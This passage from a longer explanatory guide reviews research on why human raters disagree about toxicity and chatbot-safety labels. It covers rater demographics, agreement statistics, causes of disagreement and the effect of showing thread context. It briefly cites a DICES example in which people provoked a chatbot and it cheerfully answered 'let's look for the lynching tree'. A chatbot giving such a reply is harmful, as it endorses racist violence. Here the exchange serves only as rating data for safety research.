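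Grouping raters by country therefore adds about two percentage points to the 19% of labels that would differ between random groups anyway. Agreement varied widely between pairs of countries. Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74.0% of posts, seven points below the random groups, while Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7%, more than the random groups did. Part of Singapore's difference may come from recruitment, since its raters came through a different crowdsourcing company. The random draws also reshuffled ratings separately for every post, which spreads a strict rater's influence across groups and understates how much the baseline varies. Still, the gap for Singapore and South Africa is more than eight times the usual variation between random groups, so individual strict raters are unlikely to explain all of it.

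### Experience, religion and other traits

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 comments from a set of 107,620 taken from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. The researchers estimated how each of the raters' traits changed the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant.

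| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) |
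| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 |

If someone who is not LGBTQ+ called 20% of comments toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ person would call about 29% toxic. Kumar and colleagues think that people who have been targets of abuse may empathise with other targets, while people who have only witnessed it may have grown used to it. But they asked raters about both experiences after the rating task, and note that the comments may have influenced the answers.

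The ratio of 1.02 for conservatives is compatible with Sap and colleagues' findings, because conservatives may be more lenient towards some kinds of comment and stricter towards others, and these differences can cancel out in a mixed collection. A single odds ratio shows only how often a group objects. Religious and LGBTQ+ raters are both stricter than average here, but quite possibly about different comments.

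The ratio for LGBTQ+ raters is harder to reconcile with the result from Goyal and colleagues, who found the LGBTQ pool's odds to be only about 1.04 times the control pool's. Their entrance test is a plausible reason for the difference. It favoured candidates who agreed with the researchers' answer key, at least on subjects other than the two groups, so it would tend to remove differences between the pools before the study began. Kumar and colleagues checked attention but had no such answer key. The studies also used different comments and adjusted for different traits, so the test may not fully explain the gap. But a developer who recruits a diverse pool of raters and then trains them all to one standard may lose much of the diversity.

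Kumar and colleagues also tried adjusting Perspective, as it stood around 2020, to different people. With the best single cut-off for everyone, it matched people's own wishes about which comments to filter 37% of the time. Separate cut-offs for each age group raised this to 44% at most, and cut-offs by race, politics or LGBTQ+ status hardly helped. A separate cut-off for each person raised it to 68% on average. This last gain is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the single cut-off to optimise a different measure, and a filter that removed nothing would probably have beaten 37%. They also seem to have fitted each personal cut-off to the same 20 or so ratings on which they scored it. The weak results for groups are more informative, and suggest that demographic categories are a poor substitute for asking the individual.

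In an earlier study, *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators’ Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) looked at whether differences between groups of raters carry over to a trained classifier. They used the Wikipedia personal-attack ratings, for which 2,190 of the 4,053 raters had given demographic details. For each trait, they selected comments that at least six people from each of two groups had rated, made one set of labels per group, and trained 20 classifiers on each set. They scored the classifiers by F1, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The scores below are for test labels drawn equally from both groups.

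| Group whose labels trained the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.816 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.764 |
| High school education or less | 0.873 |
| More than high school | 0.839 |
| Over 30 | 0.883 |
| Under 30 | 0.863 |
| Men | 0.829 |
| Women | 0.838 |

All the differences except the one between men and women were significant. Al Kuwatly and colleagues read this as bias that classifiers learn from raters. But if two groups held different standards, classifiers trained on each group's labels should be the best at predicting that group's labels. Instead, classifiers trained on native speakers' labels did better on both groups' labels. On non-native speakers' labels, they scored 0.818, while classifiers trained on non-native speakers' labels scored 0.786. One explanation is that non-native speakers missed some attacks that native speakers recognised, which would be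 a difference in understanding more than in values. The same pattern appears for education, where that explanation fits less well. The significance tests compared repeated training runs on the same few thousand comments, so they don't show that the differences would hold for other comments.

Findings on rater gender vary from one study to the next. Gender made no significant difference in the Wikipedia classifiers or in the survey of 17,280 people. But women rated the five anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did, and Lee and colleagues found that hate speech labels differed by gender. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe similarly mixed results elsewhere. In one study of how safe chatbot conversations were, ratings did not differ much by race or gender alone, but did differ between combinations of the two. A developer therefore can't assume that balancing the rater pool on the traits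 that mattered in one dataset will make a difference in another.

### Should the targeted group do the rating?

Goyal and colleagues argue that people who belong to a group are best placed to judge comments about it. They may recognise a coded insult that outsiders read as innocent, or know that a phrase outsiders find shocking is ordinary within the group. They also bear the harm when a classifier gets it wrong. The usual definition of a toxic comment, one likely to make people leave a discussion, supports the argument. If a comment attacks gay people, gay readers are among the most likely to leave, and their reactions are more direct evidence than a stranger's guess about them.

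A representative pool doesn't solve this, because each comment gets so few ratings. Goyal and colleagues cite population shares of 4.5% for LGBTQ Americans and 13.4% for African Americans. The median comment in Civil Comments has four raters. If every comment had four raters drawn at random from a pool with those shares, about 83% of comments would have no LGBTQ rater and 56% would have no African American rater. When one does take part, the other three can outvote them. To learn how members of a group rate comments about that group, a project has to recruit them deliberately.

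The main difficulty is that people in the same group often disagree. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. On a measure like Krippendorff's alpha, agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 between people inside and outside a region. The researchers had deliberately picked many contested comments, which lowers agreement everywhere, but five raters from one region still can't represent it. When the researchers grouped people by moral values instead, one group agreed more (0.18) and another even less (0.07). They warn that efforts to diversify rater pools risk reducing people's differences to demographics.

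Members of a group can also be prejudiced against it, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. Judging by the 15-post study, a developer who wants raters to recognise anti-Black posts would learn far more from their racial attitudes than from their race. But recruiting by attitude is more openly political, because the developer decides in advance which opinions count. Sap and colleagues list several dataset makers who chose raters for their liberal views, and add that researchers have still found bias against AAE in some of the resulting datasets.

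Raters with expertise in one subject can also make errors on another, as can classifiers trained on their ratings. Goyal and colleagues summarise a 2016 study in which amateur raters were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to mislabel content as racist or sexist. They also cite later work in which a classifier trained on expert ratings flagged tweets associated with Black users as sexist nearly twice as often as those associated with white users.

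Many comments also have no single target. One in the Goyal collection sarcastically suggests that Christians make an exception to "love your neighbour" when the neighbour is gay. Four of the five control raters marked it as toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. The comment insults religious people, if anyone, but the study did not recruit a pool of religious raters. Someone has to decide whom each comment targets before assigning it to raters, and that decision is partly the judgement the raters are supposed to make. Goyal and colleagues assigned raters who were both African American and LGBTQ to only one of the two pools, which kept the pools from overlapping but would make little sense for comments about people who are both.

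Sending abuse about a group to its own members also exposes them to more of it than other raters see. Goyal and colleagues limited comments that Perspective scored above 0.6 to 30% of the total, told raters why they had been recruited, and gave them a chatroom for support. Collecting information about identity can also be unsafe. Davani and colleagues set no recruitment quotas for non-binary people because collecting that information is unsafe in many countries, and they did not ask about sexual orientation.

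These objections apply more to giving a group the final say than to asking for its ratings. Goyal and colleagues recommend having specialised pools rate comments that mention an identity and checking whether their ratings differ from everyone else's. That requires more than five raters per pool, to distinguish a real difference from chance, and an ordinary pool of the same size for comparison. Finding a difference doesn't settle which ratings to use. Davani and colleagues decline to call any cultural group's labels more "correct" than another's, and point out that a group's greater readiness to take offence doesn't by itself justify a different policy for that group. A developer building a reward still has to choose, but keeping the pools' ratings separate in the data at least lets other people see that choice and try a different one.

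## Finding out why raters disagree

A toxic share of 0.4 shows that raters disagreed, but not why. Some may have been careless, some may have mistaken a joke for an insult, and some may hold views that no explanation would change. More ratings will average out carelessness, but they won't resolve a difference in values. Researchers usually start by measuring how much raters disagree, which takes some care.

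### What an agreement score measures

Suppose two raters judge ten comments. They both call one toxic, both call seven not toxic, and split on the other two, so they agree on 80% of the comments. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the comments are harmless, and two people who barely read them could also agree most of the time by nearly always answering "not toxic".

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

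alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed disagreement is 2 comments out of 10, or 0.2. The expected disagreement is how often two ratings would differ if someone put all 20 into a hat and drew a pair. Four of the 20 are "toxic" and 16 are "not toxic", so the chance of drawing one of each is

(4/20 × 16/19) + (16/20 × 4/19) ≈ 0.337

and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.337, or about 0.41.

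Now suppose the raters had both called four comments toxic and four not toxic, and split on two as before. They would still agree on 80%, but the expected disagreement would rise to 0.526 and alpha to 0.62. At the other extreme, *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes a batch of 100 posts with a single case of hate speech, which one rater catches and the other misses. They agree on 99% of the posts, but Cohen's kappa and alpha are both 0. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a milder case. Raters agreed on whether a tweet was a scam more than 97% of the time, but kappa was lower than you would expect from that, partly because scams are rare and partly because they are hard to label consistently.

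Alpha values from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless toxic comments are about equally common in both. Adding comments by blocked users, as the Wikipedia researchers did, can raise alpha even if people rate comments the same way.

Alpha also doesn't show why raters disagree. In the ten-comment example, one rater may have called both disputed comments toxic, in which case that rater may simply be stricter. Or each rater may have called one of them toxic, which suggests that they object to different things or that each made a mistake. Alpha is 0.41 either way, because the calculation doesn't take into account who gave which rating.

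### Five causes and how to tell them apart

The line "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" could divide raters for at least five reasons. Someone may have clicked the wrong button. The words fit both friendly teasing and contempt, so two careful readers may understand them differently. Raters may lack context, such as the parent comment. Two raters may both find the line slightly rude but disagree about how rude a comment must be to count as toxic. Or they may differ in values, because one thinks people who tell on others deserve some mockery and the other thinks nobody does.

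| Cause | If the same person rates it again later | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The answer often changes | Very fast answers, or a written reason that doesn't fit the rating |
| Ambiguous text | The answer may change | Raters describe different meanings |
| Missing context | The answer tends to stay the same | Ratings move when raters see the context |
| Different thresholds | The answer tends to stay the same | One rater flags nearly everything the other does, and more |
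| Different values | The answer tends to stay the same | Each rater flags comments that the other accepts, and their reasons conflict |

Having raters label the same comments twice, far enough apart that they don't just remember their first answers, shows how much disagreement to expect from accidental errors alone. If each answer has a 5% chance of being an error, someone who rates the same comments twice will contradict themselves on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of them. Two people who agree about every comment will give different labels equally often. If two raters' labels differ on 20% of comments, errors account for about half of that, and the rest needs another explanation.

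*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends asking raters to label the same items twice, especially when the task is subjective. People may disagree about the best flavour of ice cream, but each person should give much the same answer when asked again. According to the paper, no earlier hate speech project was known to have done this. Without repeat ratings, a dataset maker can only guess how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness.

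Thresholds are easier to check, because a strict rater flags more items overall. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater joined two experienced ones and found stigma in 66.7% of items, compared with their 30.0% and 24.7%. The published agreement scores imply that the new rater gave the same answer as each colleague about 55% of the time. Unrelated answers given at those rates would have matched 42% to 43% of the time. If the new rater had flagged everything each colleague did, plus other items, the answers would have matched 63% and 58% of the time, respectively. The actual agreement is closer to these figures, especially for the second colleague, so overall strictness could explain most of the disagreement but not all of it. Dataset makers can adjust for strictness by comparing each person's answers with that person's own average, but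 they then lose any information in how often each person objects.

To tell whether raters disagree because a comment is ambiguous or because their values differ, researchers need to know what the raters were thinking, so they can ask them to highlight the words behind each rating. If two raters highlight different words, they may have noticed different things. If they highlight the same words but give opposite ratings, the cause is more likely a difference in interpretation, threshold or values than inattention. A written reason can narrow down the cause further, since "he's only teasing" and "she deserved it" both defend a comment but on different grounds.

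The reason someone gives may not be the real one, though. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) cites research by Roussos and Dovidio on hate speech against Black people. Participants with more anti-Black prejudice tended to appeal to freedom of speech and were less likely to see a hate crime. A researcher who read only their reasons might attribute the disagreement to a principle about speech, when it was also related to their feelings about the target.

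### How ToxiREX sorted its disagreements

For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) collected both written reasons and highlighted words. Their test set has just under 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages, and three people rated each comment with its thread in view. If raters thought a comment might be toxic for reasons beyond its wording, they wrote a sentence stating its main toxic implication. They then answered questions about whom the implication concerned, whether it was negative, and whether it attributed a behaviour, quality or situation to them. They also marked the relevant words.

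Raters did not reach high agreement even when they saw the thread. Fleiss' kappa for the first question ranged from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish. Agreement was among the lowest for English (0.35) and Dutch, even though experts rated those comments and students rated the others. The question asked whether a comment might be "(perceived as) potentially toxic, polarizing, or otherwise negative", which leaves raters a lot of room to apply different thresholds.

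The three English raters later went back over 47 comments to work out why their answers had differed. They first corrected their own mistakes, with one another's answers in front of them, and then sorted what was left. They called a disagreement orthogonal if the answers differed but were all correct. It was subjective if they read the comment differently but accepted each other's reading as valid, and disjunct if they couldn't explain it in any of these ways. (A further category, for answers that differed only because an earlier answer had, applies to single questions.) The published percentages correspond to these counts for each comment's implication as a whole:

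| Result | Comments |
|---|---|
| All three gave the same account | 2 |
| Errors only | 3 |
| Orthogonal, in 7 cases combined with another cause | 15 |
| Subjective, in 7 cases combined with another cause | 17 |
| Disjunct, in 6 cases combined with another cause | 10 |

In one orthogonal case, the raters read a comment about the earthquake in Turkey and the country's turn towards religion. One rater recorded harm coming to Muslim Turks, and the others recorded bad behaviour by President Erdogan or his government. The comment implies both. In a subjective case, the raters couldn't tell whether a complaint about the Capitol riot was aimed at Republicans in general or only at far-right supporters of Trump.

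Carelessness alone explains 3 of the 45 disagreements, so collecting more ratings to average out mistakes would have resolved few of them. Carelessness mattered more on simpler questions, such as whether an implication was positive, negative or neutral, where it alone explained the disagreement on 10 of the 21 comments on which raters differed.

Schouten and colleagues conclude that the data are of high quality, noting that purely disjunct cases make up no more than 9% for any single question. Over whole implications, however, 10 of the 47 comments (21%) involved a disagreement that the raters couldn't resolve. The raters who had disagreed also did the sorting themselves, and colleagues may be generous in judging whether each other's readings are valid.

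The biggest limitation is that all three raters had already agreed that each of the 47 comments had a toxic implication. So the exercise explains disagreements about what a comment implies, but not the split votes that produce a toxic share of 0.4. It does show that raters who agree a comment is toxic can disagree about why. All 47 comments would get a label of 1, but the raters gave the same account of what was toxic in only two of them.

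### Group differences in DICES

Sap and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues found links between raters' backgrounds or beliefs and their ratings, but in most cases only a few people rated each text. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters were spread across racial groups, ages and genders. Since they all rated the same conversations, differences between demographic groups can't come from differences in what they read.

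Safety is broader than toxicity. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, and a "yes" to any of them labeled the conversation unsafe. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

In one exchange, a person writes "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called the exchange unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. They suggest that the history of violence against Black Americans explains the gap. This is plausible, but the gap could also be due to chance. Two groups of this size drawn from the same population would differ by that much on about one in fifty evenly divided conversations, and the researchers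 had 350 conversations from which to choose an example.

Their statistical analysis is better evidence. It covers these ratings and those that people in India and the United States gave another 990 conversations. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely, although neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone. Age had a strong effect of its own. According to the paper's discussion, younger raters reported more unsafe conversations, but one passage in the results states the opposite. The model also has no term for country, so some of the effect attributed to being South Asian may be a difference between raters in India and the United States.

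Groups also differed in how much their members agreed with each other, but the ranking depends on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latino raters agreed most on a measure of reliability between raters, while white raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. A group whose members nearly always say "safe" will score high on the second measure, for the same reason that the two raters in the ten-comment example agreed 80% of the time.

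Safety policy specialists also labelled the 350 conversations, and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. They labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd labelled them safe, and did the reverse for only 4%. Careless mistakes by the crowd are unlikely to explain this difference, because they would mostly cancel out across a hundred raters. The specialists write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may have known rules that the crowd didn't, or they may have set a lower threshold for calling a conversation unsafe.

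Before the analysis, the researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters for reasons such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating. According to Homan and colleagues, disagreeing with other raters unusually often could also put a rater under review. A person checked each case before removing anyone, but the disagreement criterion can flag sincere dissenters along with careless workers. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they still need better ways to tell sincere beliefs from error.

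### Predicting one person's rating

If a rater's background shapes their ratings, knowing it should help predict those ratings. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on 5,002 raters from the survey by Kumar and colleagues, each of whom had rated about 22 comments. They trained a model with a separate output for every rater, which learned that person's habits from their past ratings. They then added a component shared by everyone in the same demographic group, such as women or people aged 18 to 24. As a control, they assigned people to random groups of the same sizes.

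The table gives F1 scores as percentages for new comments by the same raters.

| Raters | Past ratings only | With real groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

The three versions did not differ significantly for these groups or any of the others, so real groups helped no more than random ones. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

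The test made it hard for demographics to improve the predictions, because the model could already learn from each person's own ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tried to predict ratings by people the model had never seen. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open language model from 2024, on five datasets, including the 350 DICES conversations. They gave it each text either alone or with the rater's age, gender, race and education, the rater's identification number, or both.

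For raters the model had seen in training, these traits improved predictions somewhat, but the number improved them much more, and adding the traits to the number brought no further gain. For new raters, the traits added almost nothing. Among the raters seen in training, the traits mainly improved predictions for people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data, with no consistent improvement for people with common combinations. The model had been using the traits to recognise individuals whose ratings it had already learned.

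Orlikowski and colleagues discuss a conflicting study by Fleisig and colleagues (2023), in which adding raters' demographic details improved predictions, but adding their identification numbers made predictions worse than using the text alone. They suspect that the results depend on the choice of dataset and model. Their own study used American raters and considered only four traits. It left out beliefs, which Sap and colleagues found more informative than race.

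### How both findings can hold

Suppose people in group A call 35% of comments toxic on average and people in group B call 45% toxic, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points within each group. Then about two-thirds of group A call between 15% and 55% of comments toxic, and about two-thirds of group B call between 25% and 65% toxic.

With a thousand raters in each group, a researcher would measure the 10-point gap to within about 2 points, which is precise enough to show that the difference is real. But knowing which group a particular rater belongs to would only reduce the typical error in guessing that rater's strictness from 20.6 points to 20. If the researcher picked one rater at random from each group, the one from group A, which is more lenient on average, would be the stricter of the two 36% of the time.

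If the guesser can see how that person rated 20 other comments, the typical error falls to about 9 points, and adding the person's group reduces it by less than a tenth of a point. This is roughly the situation in the 2023 experiment, where the model had past ratings for every rater.

Homan and colleagues' tables show much the same result. A model that used only the rater and conversation behind each rating explained 58.8% of the variation. One that also used the rater's race, gender, age and education, and the phase of data collection, explained 60.4%. The comparison is approximate because the two models appear to have used somewhat different sets of ratings.

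A label averages over people, so the gap between groups can affect a reward even when it barely predicts how any individual will rate. With many raters per comment, replacing group A with group B would raise the average toxic share from 0.35 to 0.45 and lower the average reward by 0.1. With few raters, differences between individuals matter more. Four people from group A will be stricter on average than four from group B about a quarter of the time, so a developer who recruits one small panel from each group can easily conclude that the wrong group is stricter.

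Group differences may also be concentrated in a few texts. For the lynching exchange, if we predict each rater's answer using the more common answer among all 48 Black and white raters, we are right 52% of the time. If we use the more common answer within the rater's own racial group, we are right 67% of the time. If one conversation in twenty were like this and race made no difference to the rest, knowing each rater's race would improve accuracy over the whole dataset by less than one percentage point.

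Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) expected a rater's group to help more in predicting ratings of comments about that group. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) build their model around that idea in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*. Their model takes the rater's group and the group a comment targets, and predicts a separate rating for each pairing, such as women rating comments about women. They report better predictions on two toxicity datasets. The developer can then give more weight to the predicted ratings of the targeted group, but has to choose the weights.

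## Deciding how much of the conversation to show

In an example from Xenos and colleagues, the reply "Keep the hell out" answers the question "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?" The reply alone reads like an order to go away, so a rater who sees only that will probably call it toxic, but the same rater probably wouldn't if they also saw the question.

Raters for Civil Comments and most other toxicity datasets did not see the parent comment. A developer who collects new ratings can show raters the parent, the whole thread, or the post that started it. Several research teams have measured how this context affects the labels, and they disagree about whether it makes comments look more toxic or less.

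### Two studies with opposite results

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw the parent comment and the discussion's title. Three people in each group rated each comment. The majority label was toxic for 4.4% of the comments when shown alone and 6.4% when shown in context. With context, the label changed to toxic for nine comments (3.6%) and to non-toxic for four (1.6%).

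The researchers report a significant increase, but these labels are weak evidence for it. If context were equally likely to push a label either way, at least nine of the 13 changes would be towards "toxic" about 13% of the time. Two groups that saw the same thing would also disagree about some comments. In the researchers' larger dataset, raters agreed with an alpha of about 0.7. If agreement was similar here, chance alone could change up to about 3% of the labels, more than half of the 5.2% that changed.

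The larger dataset is better evidence. It has 20,000 other Wikipedia comments, half rated alone and half rated in context. Raters labeled 0.6% of the first half toxic and 1.5% of the second, a gap too large to come from how the comments were split. But no comment was rated both ways, so nobody can tell which labels context would have changed.

Xenos and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2020 study, got the opposite result. They took 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, which already had ratings made without context, and asked five new raters to judge each one after showing them the comment it replied to. With this context, the share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of the comments and rose for 9.6%. The yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7%.

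They call this consistent with the earlier study, which they say found fewer toxic comments in context, although it had found more. Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022) make the reverse mistake in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech*, citing Xenos and colleagues as having found more toxicity in context. Readers who rely on these summaries could conclude either that context increases the number of comments judged toxic or that it reduces it.

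Ljubešić and colleagues identify a real weakness in the later study. The two sets of ratings came from different projects on different crowdsourcing platforms, very probably with different raters. If the new raters were more lenient, the shares of comments rated toxic would have fallen even if nobody had read the parent comments.

The number of raters also affects how often the share calling a comment toxic changes. Suppose each rater has a 5% chance of calling a certain comment toxic, with or without context. Ten raters are more likely than five to include at least one who does. If ten people rate the comment alone and five rate it in context, the share will fall 31% of the time and rise 21% of the time, even though context has no effect. Xenos and colleagues say that ten people originally rated each comment. If the number was usually four, as Yue and Vance's counts suggest, falls and rises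 would be about equally common (18% and 19%). In both cases many shares change by chance, so the 24.3% and 9.6% can't be treated as the effect of context.

### Swearing and the starting rate

In a better-controlled comparison, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021, *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*) found that far fewer tweets were judged abusive when raters saw the context. Three workers rated each of 8,018 tweets with the preceding tweets shown, and about three months later three workers from the same pool rated each tweet without them. At least two of the three raters called the tweet abusive in 18% of cases without context and 10% with it.

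One of these tweets contains the line "I'm fucking hanging up now," which sounds like the end of a quarrel when read alone but is a joke in reply to someone planning an angry phone call about an unanswered email. Without the thread, raters were largely marking profanity. Menini and colleagues measured how closely the "abusive" label followed the presence of a swear word, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and found 0.77 for tweets shown alone and 0.39 for tweets in context.

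Menini and colleagues say their result contradicts the Wikipedia study, and *Graphically Speaking* (2025) still describes the two findings as contrasting. The findings are easier to reconcile if we ask separately how often context changes a comment's label from toxic to harmless and how often it does the reverse. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, counted 1,070 tweets whose label changed. Combined with the published totals, this count implies that about 871 tweets went from abusive to not abusive and 199 went the other way.

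| | 250 Wikipedia comments | 8,018 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic or abusive when shown alone | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| Of these, harmless in context | 36% | 59% |
| Of the rest, toxic or abusive in context | 3.8% | 3.0% |

The 36% comes from only 11 comments, so it could easily have been much higher or lower. Showing context changed the label to toxic for a similar share of harmless-looking comments in both studies. Far more of the tweets looked abusive without context, so there were far more toxic labels that context could remove. If context had the same effect on the Wikipedia comments as on the tweets, 2.6% of all the comments would lose the toxic label and 2.9% would gain it, a slight net rise. At the tweets' rates, context lowers the total number of toxic labels when more than about 5% of comments look toxic alone, and raises it when fewer do.

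A developer therefore learns little from the average toxicity rate. Annotators who don't see the context can rate casual swearing too harshly and politely worded malice too leniently. A reward classifier trained on their labels learns both errors, even if the overall rate is about right.

Some labels changed for reasons unrelated to context. A researcher on Anuchitanukul's team reread all 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed and judged that 55% of them needed context. In another 21%, the raters who saw the tweet alone had made a mistake, and in 10%, the raters who saw the thread had made one. The remaining 14% were unclear with or without context, so their labels were arbitrary. By this count, about 7% of all the tweets in the study needed context, though that figure depends on one person's judgement.

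Showing raters more of the thread seems to make them call fewer tweets abusive, but the effect is smaller than it appears from the raw figures. In context, raters called 12% of tweets abusive when there was one preceding tweet, 10% when there were two to five, and 6% when there were more than five. But raters also called tweets from longer threads abusive less often without context (20%, 18% and 14%). Relative to those rates, context reduced abusive labels by 42%, 47% and 56%.

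### When the question changes along with the context

Researchers at City, University of London and Imperial College London tested a different kind of context, the title and image of the post that a comment answers. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023) used 1,500 comments that moderators had removed from Reddit. Some raters saw only the comment, and others also saw the post's title and image. By majority label, 28.1% of the comments were toxic when shown alone and 31.1% when shown in context.

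The raters who saw the post, however, were answering a broader question, because they had to say whether the whole sample was toxic, including the title and image. When they said yes, they also marked which parts were to blame, and in 15.7% of these cases they marked only the title or image. Individual ratings were "toxic" 33.5% of the time without context and 37.9% with it. Excluding the ratings where only the title or image was marked lowers the second figure to about 32%, slightly below the first. The reported increase may therefore come from offensive posts rather than from a change in how people saw the comments. A reward trained on such labels would penalise a harmless reply for appearing under an offensive picture.

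The effect also depended on the raters' politics. On the 500 comments used for this comparison, context raised the toxic proportion from 27.4% to 34.8% among left-leaning raters and from 23.4% to 31.0% among those in the centre. Among right-leaning raters it fell from 10.2% to 4.8%. Each of these figures could come from as few as 30 people, so a few unusual raters could have affected them. But if the pattern is real, showing context to a politically mixed pool would move its members' ratings further apart.

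Raters may also bring context of their own. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares ratings by members of a targeted group with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than group members did, and content about Asian people as less toxic. Familiarity with the group may give raters some of the context that an outsider would get from reading the thread, though the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

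Ljubešić and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled experiment. Ten students in Ljubljana, all with long experience of rating hate speech, judged 10,759 YouTube comments about the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first round, they read whole discussion threads under the videos. In the second, two weeks later, they saw comments one at a time in random order. Two students rated each comment in each round, and no student rated the same comment twice.

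Raters agreed slightly more when they saw comments in context, with a median alpha of 0.617 against 0.582. The gain was larger for replies (from 0.548 to 0.600) than for comments that started a thread (from 0.607 to 0.617), as you would expect if the thread was helping. Some of the gain may instead come from reading order. Raters in the first round read the comments in much the same order, so any influence of one comment on the rating of the next would tend to affect both raters alike. Bourgeade, Li and colleagues, in *Humans Need Context, What about Machines?*, call surrounding messages vital for accurate human annotation, which is a stronger claim than a gain of 0.035 supports.

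Madhyastha and colleagues, by contrast, found that raters agreed less with context. In their comparison of men and women, for instance, Fleiss' kappa was 0.36 without context and 0.20 with it. Their crowd workers had to combine a picture, a title and a comment into one verdict, while the Ljubljana students rated only the comment and had practised on tens of thousands of others. Context seems to help raters agree when they know exactly which text they are judging.

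The students found slightly more hate speech in context, calling 28.4% of comments unacceptable, compared with 25.9% when they saw the comments alone. This doesn't fit the pattern in the tweets, since a starting rate of 25.9% should have left plenty of room for a fall. The instructions may explain the difference from the tweets. The students had a separate category for vulgar language, which they used for only about 1% of comments, so swearing had probably not inflated the ratings made without context.

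The largest relative difference was for incitement to violence. In 62 pairs of ratings, a comment was judged violent in context and acceptable alone, while the reverse happened in 23. Under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress, someone wrote "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb". Both raters who saw the thread called this violent, and both who saw only the comment found it acceptable. According to Ljubešić and colleagues, extreme disagreements like this one depended more on the video and the general discussion than on the comment being answered, so showing raters only that comment as context would not have resolved them.

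### Why raters skip long threads

Even if the whole discussion matters, showing raters all of it may not help. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried this in early tests, workers tended to ignore the context altogether.

The workers had good reason to skip the earlier comments. In the comments used by Xenos and colleagues, the average reply has 57 words and its parent has 69, so reading both takes more than twice as long as reading the reply alone. With five earlier comments of that length, a rater would have to read about 400 words per question. Crowd workers usually earn a fixed amount per answer (Madhyastha and colleagues paid three cents for a comment alone and six with its context), so someone who skips the thread earns more per hour. Skipping it is also hard to detect because the answer is usually the same.

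When raters skip the context they are shown, their ratings look like ratings made without it. A developer who then compares the two sets will conclude that context hardly matters, even though few raters may have read it.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues went back to showing only the parent and the title, and made raters read the parent by asking whether it was more, less or equally toxic compared with the reply. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022), raters first saw only the parent and had to wait a few seconds, depending on its length, before they could reveal the reply, then wait again before answering. Neither method proves that raters paid attention, but both leave them little to gain by skipping the parent. The Ljubljana students could manage full threads partly because they were trained and had to read every comment anyway in order to rate it.

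### Why average accuracy hides the problem

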